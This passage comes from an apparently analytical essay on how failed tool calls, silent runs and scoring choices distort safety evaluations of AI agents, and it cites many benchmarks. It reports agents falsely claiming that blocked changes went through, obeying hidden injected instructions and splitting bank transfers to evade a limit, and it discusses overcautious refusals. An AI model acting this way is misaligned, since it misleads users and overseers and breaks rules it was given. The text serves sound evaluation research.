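Formal wording cut the number of side effects almost in half, but this alone doesn't show that the agent was more careful. The agent also completed 33 fewer runs correctly, and the number of runs without any tool call rose by about as much.

The silent runs probably don't explain the whole drop in side effects. If the 32 additional silent runs had carried the same risk as the others, they would have removed about 3 side effects, but the actual decrease was 11. The agent may have stayed silent on the riskier tasks or done less in other runs too. Chance could also have played a part, since the drop has a p-value of 0.027 with no correction for the number of comparisons, and formal wording was the only one of the ten styles to produce a statistically significant drop. The evidence that formal wording increased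 silence is much stronger (p < 0.001).

The pattern did not appear in ToolTalk, a test of 50 conversations in which the assistant also acts through tools. Formal wording reduced the share of required calls that GPT-5.6 Terra made by about 10 percentage points, but its rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. This may be because ToolTalk's rate is calculated per call, while WorkBench's is calculated per run.

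Chen and colleagues therefore show that the same model can have fewer side effects while doing less of its work, but they do not show that failed calls were responsible. In the 33 silent runs, the agent never tried to use a tool, so the number of attempts (*a*) fell in the equation for inappropriate outputs per task, not the execution rate (*e*).

### Silence scored as good behavior

An agent that hardly ever acts can score near-perfectly on evaluations that give credit for silence. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch live video and offer help when something happens, contains 555 moments that require a response. The model Gander scored 99.09% for staying silent at the right times, but it responded correctly to only 1.08% of the 555 moments, or about 6.

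Even JoyAI, the best model on that second measure, handled only 20.00% of the required moments, so the task was hard for all the models. But a reader who saw only the silence score could not tell that Gander was almost useless as an assistant.

An evaluation can also mistakenly credit an agent for not acting. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) examines whether agents that read medical images accept a false finding from an analysis tool. An agent sees the false finding only if it calls the tool. When an agent did not call it, the evaluators initially scored the case as error-free, as though the agent had seen the false finding and rejected it.

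Counting only the cases in which the model received the false finding changed the result considerably for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. It called the tool in 8 of 15 cases and accepted the false finding in 3, so its error rate was 20.0% across all 15 cases but 37.5% across those 8. Neither figure is precise with so few cases, and the correction made little difference for the other models. In the remaining 7 cases Sonnet 5 did not call the tool, but a failed call that returned no finding would have affected the score in the same way.

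### Wrong answers per task and per answer given

The choice of denominator reverses a ranking in *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026), as it does for Claude 3 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's offers of help. The researchers collected 400 conversations between software developers, each with an indirect reference to an item on GitHub, such as "the PR I opened yesterday". The agent had to use 22 search and reading tools to find the item, then submit its URL. Most of the agents were limited to ten tool calls.

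Fuchs and colleagues report how often each model gave a correct answer, gave a wrong one or submitted nothing. Their table counts an answer as wrong if it is the address of the wrong item, an address that doesn't exist, or text that isn't a usable address. Readers can calculate the last two rates from the published percentages.

| Model | No answer | Correct | Wrong, per task | Wrong, per answer given |
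|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 52% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78% | 4% | 18% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 2% | 95% | 98% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has the lowest rate of wrong answers per task, 18% against 33% for Gemini 3 Flash. But it answered only 87 of the 400 tasks, and 72 of those answers were wrong. Its error rate per answer is therefore 83%, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash, which answered every task, is still 33%.

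Invented web addresses follow the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weaker model, submitted one in about 10% of the answers it gave, compared with 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. As a share of all tasks, its rate was lower, at about 2% compared with 6.5%, because it answered far fewer of them.

A smaller reversal occurs even between two capable models. GLM-5.1 gave slightly fewer wrong answers per task than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (151 against 160), but it left 41 tasks unanswered and was wrong slightly more often per answer given. A difference this small could be chance, but it shows that the choice of denominator can affect a close comparison.

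Failed tool calls do not explain these results, since the two Gemini models had the same tool error rate, 2.2%, and GLM-5.1 had no tool errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was different because it made no tool call in 65.5% of runs.

Llama 3.3 70B is the model whose tool calls did fail, with an error rate of 72.9%. It still answered 386 of the 400 tasks and was wrong 380 times. Almost a quarter of its answers were addresses that don't exist. Failed searches did not stop it from answering, because it could submit an answer without finding anything. It scored poorly on both measures, as it should have.

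Gemini 3 Flash also got worse when its search budget was cut from ten tool calls to one. It still answered 98% of tasks, but its rate of wrong answers per task rose from 33% to about 76%. Phone agents, by contrast, looked safer when their screenshots were removed.

The effect of a failed call depends on which step the agent loses. Failed calls are most likely to make a model look cleaner when the failing call is the one that sends the message, makes the payment or changes the file. For example, a phone agent that can't find the payment button can't pay. If the call only gathers information, the agent may deliver as much as before by guessing, and the quality may drop.

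### Malformed calls and missing output

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) comes closest to stating the problem directly. It tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the emails, files and databases they read. The usual measure is the share of attacks that succeed, and an attack succeeds only if the agent makes a particular tool call.

Shaw first gave four models ten trivial tasks that required tools. Three produced valid calls on all ten. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, produced none, because it wrote ordinary text where the harness required a tool call. Shaw reports this model's security as "unmeasurable rather than secure", reasoning that attacks on an agent that cannot act will fail whether or not it has a defense.

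A low rate of following hidden instructions need not come from inability. In Shaw's results, Llama 3.1 8B followed none of 43 hidden instructions, although it had read the planted text in 41 of those cases and completed 91.7% of ordinary tasks. Its zero is therefore evidence of resistance to these attacks, though Shaw warns that others might still work.

The argument about Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is almost exactly the claim that failed calls make a model look cleaner, but it concerns how to interpret a score. Shaw gives no attack-success rate for that model, so there is no figure for how clean it would have looked. The paper is also about attacks and does not cover redundant or otherwise unwanted outputs in normal use.

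Separate evidence shows that malformed calls can remove a lot of output. In *PainterBench* (2026), models draw by calling tools. The harness rejected 606 of Qwen3.5-9B's drawing operations because they broke the required format, for example by repeating the name of a coordinate. The harness reported each rejection and left the picture unchanged, but the model carried on without correcting the error, so its pictures contained less ink.

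PainterBench rates the creativity of drawings, and missing lines are unlikely to improve that rating. If an evaluator had counted unnecessary strokes instead, GPT-5.6 Luna would have had many, because it tended to surround its figures with ornament. Qwen3.5-9B's 606 rejected operations would have added none, whatever strokes they specified, because they drew nothing.

Shaw and PainterBench each supply part of a direct test. Published evaluations that both count malformed calls and calculate how those calls changed the quality score are hard to find. For redundancy in particular, the argument relies mainly on the arithmetic in the reminder example and on studies of other kinds of inaction.

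### Is a harmless outcome good whatever its cause?

One could object that none of this matters to the user. If a phone agent tries to tap the subscription button and fails, the user isn't charged, just as if the agent had stopped to ask, so an evaluator who records no harm is correct.

This is right about outcomes today. If a company keeps the same model, harness and tools and uses them for similar tasks, a low rate of unsafe actions reasonably predicts what its users will experience. But the cause of a low rate matters when the rate is used to predict behavior after a change, and agents change often. Tang and colleagues call harmlessness of this kind "brittle" because it may disappear once the model gets better at reading the screen and carrying out actions.

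Developers try to reduce failed tool calls. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) describes tests of agents in Plane, a project management application. Some agents called operations that did not exist. These calls failed and left the application unchanged, but the paper warns that similar mistakes could cause damage if an agent called a real operation with the wrong parameters. After two rounds of tests, the researchers revised the tools based on the failures they had seen and ran the agents again. Anyone building a product would do the same, and the failures that had been preventing bad outputs would be among the first problems they fixed.

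A model's tool use can improve without any change to the model. An earlier evaluation had concluded that Gemma 4 12B could not use tools, but Shaw traced that result to a test environment that lacked the files and records the tasks referred to. In a corrected environment, the model produced valid calls on all ten trivial tasks. If anyone had taken its earlier inactivity as evidence of safety, fixing the test would have removed that evidence.

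The screenshot experiment suggests how large the effect could be. Read in reverse, it shows that agents become much more useful and do more harm when they gain the ability to see the screen. The average unsafe rate rises from 4.1% to 13.0%, and the safe rate rises from 18.9% to 51.7%.

A rough calculation suggests that AutoGLM's unsafe rate is low partly because it takes relevant actions less often. Suppose an update let it take them as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, both on harmful instructions and in the other cases, while the unsafe share of those actions stayed the same within each group. Its unsafe rate would rise from 9.5% to about 17%, well above Gemini's 10.4%. The true figure could be higher if poor aim currently hides some of its unsafe choices, or lower if an update that improved execution also improved judgment.

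However, agents that are better at using a phone do not reliably choose safer actions. Across the eight phone agents, success in ordinary phone use correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (0.91) but only weakly with the share of relevant actions that were safe (0.24), though eight agents are too few to rule out a stronger link. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 succeeded almost equally often in ordinary phone use (53.0% and 52.8%), although Claude's taps were scored more leniently on that test. When they took a relevant action at a risky moment, the action was unsafe 12% of the time for Claude and 69% of the time for MobileAgent.

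An agent's inability to act can also cause harm, because the safe choice often requires action. An agent that cannot tap "Subscribe" may also be unable to tap "Cancel" when the user wants to stop a payment.

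## Recording where each tool call fails

If a phone agent never taps "Subscribe", it may have chosen not to, or it may have tried and missed the button. An evaluator can tell which happened only from a record of what the agent tried. The record must also show how each attempt failed, because a missing bracket, a server outage and a false success message have different causes and affect the agent's scores differently.

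### What to log

For each attempted call, the harness should save:

- the raw text the model wrote, before any cleaning
- the parse result, including the parser's error message
- the tool's name and whether that tool exists
- the result of the argument check
- the execution status, such as success, error or timeout
- the content the tool returned
- the state of the environment afterwards, such as the messages now in the outbox

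It should also add an entry whenever the model ends its turn without a call. Otherwise a silent run leaves nothing to examine.

The raw text lets evaluators check how much a result depends on the parser. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) gave 100 requests to each of five models with fewer than two billion parameters. Each request named the tool and listed every argument, so the model only had to write the call in JSON. Every model answered the requests twice, once always taking the most likely next word and once with some randomness. The parser discarded any text around the JSON. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B with some randomness, produced 79 correct calls out of 100. Because Shahriar and Mastoi had saved the full replies, they could also check that only 5 of the 100 were valid JSON without any cleaning. A harness with a strict parser would therefore have run at most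 5 of the calls.

Finding every failed tool call requires recording the returned content as well as the execution status. In the fabrication experiments by Sethi and colleagues, tools failed in eight ways, and in six of them the status was still "ok", so a log of statuses alone would list those six as successes. In one of the six, the tool returned garbage such as "#Zx!!" instead of the requested value.

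In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) copy the environment's state before and after a single tool call and compare the difference with the change the tool's description specifies. In a running evaluation, the copy made after one call can also serve as the copy from before the next, provided nothing else changes the environment in between.

Evaluators should keep failed calls separate from the model's remarks about its own mistakes. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI systems doing scientific work, has two error totals for the same 124 Claude runs. The harness detected about 310 errors, such as exceptions and timeouts. A search of the model's text for phrases such as "let me correct" added another 152, for a total of 462. A model that comments on its mistakes would look less reliable on the larger count.

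### The stages of failure

A call goes through the checks in order and stops at the first one it fails. In the table's example, an assistant should remind Dana about an invoice.

| Stage | Example log line |
|---|---|
| No call | `call=none text="Dana still has to pay the invoice."` |
| Unparseable | `raw={"tool":"send_reminder","to":"dana" parse=error:missing_brace` |
| Nonexistent tool | `parse=ok tool=remind_person lookup=not_found` |
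| Invalid arguments | `tool=send_reminder date="Fridayish" args=error:date_format` |
| Execution error | `tool=send_reminder args=ok exec=error:service_unavailable` |
| Empty result | `tool=find_contact args=ok exec=ok returned=[]` |
| Reported success without effect | `tool=send_reminder exec=ok returned="Sent" outbox_change=none` |

Hallucinated calls can fail at different stages, depending on what the model invented. An invented tool fails the name lookup, an invented argument fails the argument check, and an invented object, such as a file that doesn't exist, usually causes an execution error.

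Two of these entries are not always failures. Making no call is right if Dana has already paid, and an empty search result may be correct. The log should record only what happened, so that evaluators can decide later whether it was a failure.

When a tool call fails a check, the harness should mark the later checks as "not reached". A call that can't be parsed may also name the wrong tool, and that error would appear only after the syntax was fixed. Shahriar and Mastoi count only the earliest error in each call, so their counts can't show how many calls had a second one.

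The design of the tools also affects the stage at which a call fails. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents that work through a command line, which accepts any text. If such an agent invents an operation, it causes an execution error. An agent with a separate tool for each operation might make the same mistake by naming a nonexistent tool. Comparing the two agents stage by stage would be misleading, because the same mistake could be recorded at a different stage for each.

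### Where calls fail in practice

Small models' tool calls fail mostly because of formatting. Of the 1,000 calls in Shahriar and Mastoi's test, 658 failed, and 588 of those (89.4%) failed because the parser could not recover any JSON. Another 27 named the wrong tool, 40 lacked arguments and 3 had wrong values. The researchers never ran the tools, so there were no execution errors, and format failures made up a larger share than they would in a full test.

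The failures also varied by tool. Without randomness in its sampling, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote every calculation, email and to-do call correctly, but all 20 of its weather calls failed because of formatting errors. An evaluator counting unnecessary weather lookups would have found none, however many the model attempted.

In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) tested six open models on GAIA, both alone and in groups of cooperating agents, using tools that actually ran. Of 78,295 tool calls, 70.8% failed.

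| Model | Failed calls | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.6% | Malformed call (41.9% of failures) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6% | Unparseable output (45.1% of failures) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.0% | Malformed call (54.0% of failures) |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6% | Tool ran but returned an error or nothing |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.7% | Tool ran but returned an error or nothing |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | Tool ran but returned an error or nothing |

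The overall rate of 70.8% mainly reflects the weaker models, because they made far more calls. The simple average of the six rates is about 43%. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B failed almost five times as often as Qwen3 4B.

A call that fails during execution may already have had an effect, unlike a call rejected for its format. For example, a program may change a file before it crashes.

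Coding agents show how failed calls relate to task outcomes. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs in which an agent tried to resolve a software issue. The paper counted a call as hallucinated if it assumed something false about the environment, such as that a missing file or program module existed. Readers can calculate the last three rows of the table from the published counts.

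| | Failed runs | Resolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Calls per run | 30 | 16 |
| Hallucinated calls, as a share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Calls that broke a tool's schema, as a share of all calls | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The failed runs were almost twice as long, so the agent had more chances to make a mistake. The difference in mistakes per call is fairly small. Schema errors distinguish the two groups much better, since they were about eleven times as common per call in failed runs. But all 1,220 schema errors came from 101 runs, an average of 12 each, so a few agents that got stuck account for much of this difference.

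### Failure rates of leading models

Published rates of failed tool calls for the newest leading models are hard to find. Figures from August 2026 on a related skill suggest that some leading models almost never get a required format wrong, while others still often do. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) asks models to reason about laboratory procedures in written answers rather than tool calls, and reports how many of the 1,490 answers per model were unusable.

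| Model | Misformatted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Inkling | 1.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 7.1% |

The benchmark scores both kinds of unusable answer as zero and counts them together. That is reasonable for measuring correct answers, but it would be a mistake in a study of restraint, because Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer while GLM 5.2 tried and failed.

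In the GitHub test by Fuchs and colleagues, even the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, submitted an unreadable final answer in 0.2% of runs. GPT-5-mini and GLM-5.1 did so in 3.8%.

A short test can miss failures that appear in long sessions. In July 2026, the developer Armin Ronacher described Claude Opus 4.8 writing correct edits to a file and then adding nonsense at the end of the call. A fresh request to edit a file did not reproduce the problem, but when Ronacher continued one user's session, about 20% of calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and turning on strict mode eliminated the failures. This is one person's experience with a few sessions, so 20% is not a general failure rate for the model.

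Stronger models may have more trouble with what happens after a tool call than with making the call. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) disturbs different parts of the exchange between model and tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 96.8% of cases when the benchmark altered the tool's interface but in 56.8% when it altered the tool's output. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 95.8% and 31.9%.

Malformed calls remain a large problem for small open models, and probably for some larger ones that struggle with formats, such as GLM 5.2. For leading models, evaluators should pay more attention to long sessions and to the content that tools return.

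### The same model in different harnesses

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, comes with four harnesses. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that one of them ends the whole episode if the model writes malformed JSON. Another, called ReAct, forgives the same error. A missing bracket can therefore cause an empty run in one harness and have little effect in the other.

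The forgiving harness, ReAct, scored lowest of the four for all three models tested. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.667 over 15 tasks in the strict harness and 0.400 in ReAct. The harnesses also differ in other ways, and the gaps could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the strict harness with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867.

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) compares two harnesses that differ only in how they handle invalid calls. One rejects them, and the other carries out the evidently intended action. In one version of the test, the researchers merged the tools into a single new one, but models often kept using the old tool names. Executing those calls anyway raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-14B by 15. But with a different arrangement of tools, Qwen2.5-14B did 13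 points better when the harness rejected its invalid calls and let it try again.

A harness that tries to repair invalid tool calls would also deliver unwanted outputs that a strict harness blocks. Switching to it could raise both the task success rate and the inappropriate-output rate without any change to the model.

The call format also affects accuracy. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares calls written in JSON with short programs that call the tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 10.6 percentage points higher with programs than with JSON, but accuracy fell by 19.7 to 26.9 points for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. These three models often encoded line breaks incorrectly, which broke their programs.

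Some harnesses also repair failures. Zhang and colleagues studied ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable source. Its standard harness retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. On one task, all seven models submitted identical, correct data. When the models had to do this work themselves, four got a perfect score, but GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. A log from the standard harness should therefore record whether the model or the harness fixed each failure.

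Default settings can end a run when the evaluator didn't intend them to. For *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a version of OpenAI's Agents SDK that stopped the run by default when a model called a nonexistent tool or a tool returned an error. They changed the SDK to pass the error to the model and continue the run.

The company that hosts a model can also affect the accuracy of its tool calls. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many such companies, reports that the same model's accuracy varies considerably between them, though it sells this routing and so has an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. Its *τ²-Bench* page ranks GPT-5.1 first on airline tasks, with 80.0% on November 20, 2026, and explains that a score reflects both the model and its host. Evaluators should record the host alongside the harness version and the harness's rules for malformed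 calls.

### False success messages

MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated electronic health record. When an agent tries to change the record, the harness checks that the request is readable and returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully". Bellibatlu and colleagues found that no code actually makes the change. The grader uses this message as evidence that the change was made and never checks the record for it.

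The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The paper reports success rates on these tasks for 12 models, from 0% to 71.33%. These rates are useful for measuring whether an agent wrote the right request, but they don't measure whether the agent changed a record.

This design could penalize a careful agent. If the agent read the record, found its change missing and sent the request again, an evaluator relying on the success message would count the second request as redundant, even though the first had no effect.

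Other benchmarks share MedAgentBench's problem. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent security, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change the environment don't do everything in their descriptions. One can't switch off a scheduled payment's recurring setting but still returns a message that the payment was updated. A tool can also carry out a call that should have failed, which then becomes a delivered output. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a tool for adding mobile data should accept only active phone lines, but it also adds data to suspended lines and bills the customer.

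Real software can mislead agents in the same way. Bechard and colleagues asked agents to use a feature that lets an administrator act as another user in ServiceNow, a platform for managing company IT. The command-line agent received the standard code for success, but the switch between users never took effect because it depended on the browser's cookies. The agent failed every task of this kind.

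### Recovered and unrecovered failures

Li and colleagues found no significant tendency for models with more failed calls to complete fewer tasks on Toolathlon, their benchmark of 108 tasks in 32 applications, so failed calls may not all do lasting damage. They suggest that error messages may help a model understand a tool and correct its next call. Calls to nonexistent tools were more likely to hurt performance, but leading models made few of them.

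This result does not rule out a moderate relationship. Li and colleagues' main results cover 17 model configurations, so only a correlation stronger than about 0.48 would be statistically significant. Within most models, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. Harder tasks may cause both errors and failure, so this difference does not prove that the errors caused the failures.

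Bechard and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts at 330 ServiceNow tasks. Errors made up a similar share of its calls in successful and failed tasks. In one example, an agent ordering an iPad made mistakes in its JSON and tried web addresses that did not exist. It then saved the request to a file, tried other addresses and completed the order. The comparison covers only one model on one platform, and weaker models may recover less often.

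Zhao and colleagues analyzed the GAIA runs with two methods that infer causes from patterns in data. The success rate of tool calls in the first round was the only direct cause of correct answers they found with both methods. The estimated effect was small (0.068), and this kind of inference is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Counting errors can't show whether an agent recovered. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on a ComtradeBench task, and every run began with a request for page 0, although the pages start at 1. In 14 runs, the model tried page 1 after three or four rejections and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request four to nine times and then submitted an empty data set, so a run with four rejections could have succeeded or failed. The server had marked the error as worth retrying, which may have encouraged the repeats.

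The log should record unrecovered failures separately from recovered ones, because only an unrecovered failure removes an output and can make a model seem to produce fewer inappropriate outputs.

Under Shan and colleagues' workable definition, an agent has recovered when it runs the command it intended, without error and on the correct target. They followed 1,606 cases in which a hallucinated call had an identifiable target. Agents recovered in 1,120 of them, after a median of 3 steps. In the other 30.3%, they never retried, continued for a median of 18 steps and eventually failed the task. The 1,606 cases exclude editing commands that the harness rejected, because agents rarely repeat the same one. Calls rejected by the harness made up about half of all hallucinated calls, so the overall recovery rate could be quite different.

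Preventing failures that agents would recover from anyway may save time without raising success. Shan and colleagues built a checker that warns an agent about a hallucinated call before it runs. On 79 tasks, the checker cut running time by 15.8%, but the agent resolved about as many tasks as before.

To apply the distinction, an evaluator can give each intended action an identifier, link every attempt to it and assign one outcome when the run ends:

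- **Recovered by the model:** a corrected call, a retry or another tool achieved the intended effect.
- **Repaired by the harness:** an automatic retry or a lenient parser achieved it.
- **Unrecovered:** the run ended without the effect.
- **Withdrawn:** the model no longer wanted the action.

The last outcome requires judgment. Suppose a reminder fails to send, and the assistant stops trying after reading that Dana has paid. Counting this as an unrecovered failure would deny the assistant credit for a good decision. If the assistant stops without giving a reason, the evaluator should record the failure as unrecovered, because the log contains no evidence that the assistant decided against sending the reminder.

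## Counting attempts, failures and empty runs

Suppose an assistant writes an email to a customer that reveals a confidential figure, but the tool call to send it fails. The log contains the attempt, but the customer received nothing. The evaluator has to decide whether this counts as an inappropriate output, and how to count runs that end with nothing to judge. Published benchmarks handle both cases differently, and the choice can change a model's score by several percentage points.

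### Scoring what the agent tried to do

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools in settings such as a pharmaceutical company and a law office, then asked for data the models should not fetch. Their main measure, TC-safe, marks a run as safe only if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. In some runs, software blocked forbidden calls, but a blocked call still counts the same as a completed one.

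Blocking reduced personal data leaks in all six models' replies, but it had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An evaluator who looked only at leaks would have credited the models with an improvement that came from the blocking software.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to ordinary office work. Era simulates a company's business systems, such as customer records, support tickets and chat channels. The agent can call any operation, but a gateway blocks and records every attempted change. The graders grade each blocked call as if it had succeeded, so a blocked message containing a confidential score still counts as a disclosure.

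Blocking every change also affects what the agent does next, because in most tasks the gateway reports the refusal to the agent. The most common violation, in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, was a false claim, typically that a refused change had gone through. Many of those claims would have been true with working tools. The overall violation rate of 40% therefore applies to agents whose changes all fail, and it could be lower in a company where changes succeed. Working tools would make less difference to the 249 runs in which an agent sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, because the attempt itself was the violation.

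Scoring attempts also requires a rule about what information the model had at the time. A model can send a change and a message announcing it in the same turn, before it receives the result showing that the change failed. Sadon and colleagues do not count that message as a false claim, but they do count a message about a change the model never attempted. They decided this after seeing a first version of the results, and the rulings they made then turned 33 runs into violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. Writing such rules before running the models is safer.

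An attempt-based score can still miss attempts. The rules in *Mind the GAP* check for particular tools and, in two of the six settings, particular arguments. If a harness discards a malformed call before a rule can check it, the score shows no attempt, and the evaluator needs the raw text to find it.

### Scoring what happened

An evaluator can instead score the consequences of an agent's actions. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge the immediate and later effects of an agent's proposed actions. The judge gave a score from 0 to 3 based on how likely and severe the harm would be, with 3 meaning completely safe. Unlike a yes-or-no measure of attempts, this scale can distinguish deleting a temporary file from wiping a disk.

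Scoring an agent by the effects of its calls makes most failed risky calls look harmless. If an agent tries to wipe a disk and the call fails, the files are still there. A failed attempt to cancel a payment is an exception, because the payment still goes through.

An effect score therefore suits a company that will deploy the same model, harness and tools, while an attempt score suits one that plans to change them.

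### Reporting attempts and effects together

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured speech, attempts and effects separately. They built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums to get around it. Each model received the same requests in three conditions:

- **Speech:** the model had no tools, and the evaluators checked whether its text broke the rules.
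- **Attempt:** the model had tools, and the bank blocked forbidden transfers.
- **Effect:** the model had tools, and the bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through.

For requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in its text, so a test of the text alone would have found no violations. But the model attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41% of cases.

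The 82% and the 41% come from separate runs, so comparing them does not show that half of the attempts failed. The bank allowed forbidden transfers in the runs that produced the 41%, and the model may have behaved differently there. In one example, it tried to send $2,000 at once when the bank blocked violations, but split the sum into two transfers when the bank allowed violations.

Recording the attempt and the effect of each call in the same run avoids this problem. In the reminder example, evaluators would report that Model B attempted 20 redundant reminders per 100 situations and delivered 8. Readers could then assess both the model's decisions and what users received, and calculate that 40% of those calls worked.

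### Where to put a run with no output

An empty run is one that delivers no output that can be judged. If Model B tries to send at most one reminder in each of its 100 situations, 72 of its runs are empty. In 42 of them a call failed, and in the other 30 Model B never tried to send anything. Sending nothing was correct in 20 of those 30 runs because the user had already acted.

The rate of redundant reminders depends heavily on what the evaluator does with these runs:

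| Treatment of Model B's empty runs | Redundant reminders |
|---|---|
| Count all 72 as clean | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Exclude the 42 with a failed call | 8 of 58 (14%) |
| Exclude all 72 | 8 of 28 (29%) |

With working tools, the rate would be 20 per 100 situations. Excluding only the failed runs gives too low a figure, even though needed and redundant reminders fail equally often in this example. Only attempted calls can fail, so this exclusion removes situations in which Model B acted and keeps all those in which it stayed silent. Excluding all 72 runs gives the correct redundant share of attempted reminders but gives Model B no credit for its 20 correct silences.

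Sethi and colleagues count empty runs as clean in their study of fabricated answers, but they designed their test to produce few of them. The model had to call a tool in its first turn and could do so again in the next two. After that it could only write text, so it couldn't avoid answering by calling the tool indefinitely.

On a success measure, empty runs usually count against the agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, counts unreadable outputs and system errors as unsuccessful trials. This can understate an agent's capability but not overstate it. If an evaluator scores every empty run as zero for both success and inappropriate outputs, both rates fall, which makes the agent look worse on the first measure and better on the second.

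**Excluding empty runs** works if they resemble the other runs, but often they don't. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments. The parser could not extract a yes or no from 7.09% of 84,088 responses. This share ranged from 6.29% to 9.71% between test conditions and varied far more between models, from 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. Many of the unreadable responses from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6 were long, conditional answers beginning with phrases such as "This depends on". Excluding these responses removes many of the cases in which the two models hedged.

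Sadon and colleagues exclude 33 of their 2,337 runs because the model gave no usable answer, for example when it refused to start or the provider returned an error. They acknowledge that this favors models that refuse to start hard tasks, and they publish the number of unanswered runs for each model so readers can correct for it.

Excluding unanswered runs can also make a model look worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna each had violations in 53 of 123 attempted runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's published rate is 45% and GPT-6 Luna's is 43%, because Claude Haiku 4.5 left 6 runs unanswered and these were excluded from its total. If they had been counted as clean, both rates would be 43%.

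Keeping empty runs as a separate category lets readers see how much of a low violation rate comes from runs without an answer. Sadon and colleagues also divide the answered runs that contain no violation. A run is "correct" if it met the goal of the task and "clean but not correct" if it didn't, for example because the model declined the work or gave a wrong answer. The table shows the four models with the lowest violation rates.

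| Model | Violation | Correct | Clean but not correct | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 81 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 88 | 8 | 0 |
| Nova Pro | 28 | 30 | 64 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 78 | 16 | 0 |

The four violation rates lie between 22% and 24%, too close to rank. But Nova Pro completed far fewer tasks than the other three models, and the fewest of the 19 models in the benchmark. Counting unanswered runs would not have revealed this, because Nova Pro had only one. In the other 64 runs, it gave an answer that broke no rule but did not complete the task.

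The benchmark also contains some benign twins, in which the requested action is proper and refusing it counts as a violation. All the models together produced only 7 such refusals, so the twins alone would hardly have revealed Nova Pro's problem either. The count of correct runs did reveal it, but code alone graded correctness, whereas people reviewed every run that the code flagged for a violation.

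**Running the task again.** In *UNPREDICTABENCH*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce random values, such as a draw from a given probability distribution, 100 times per problem. They skipped a run if the model failed to give a valid output in five consecutive retries. They report each model's rate of invalid outputs separately. The final data may barely show this rate, because a model whose output is valid only 40% of the time would fail five independent tries in a row in only about 8% of cases (0.6⁵).

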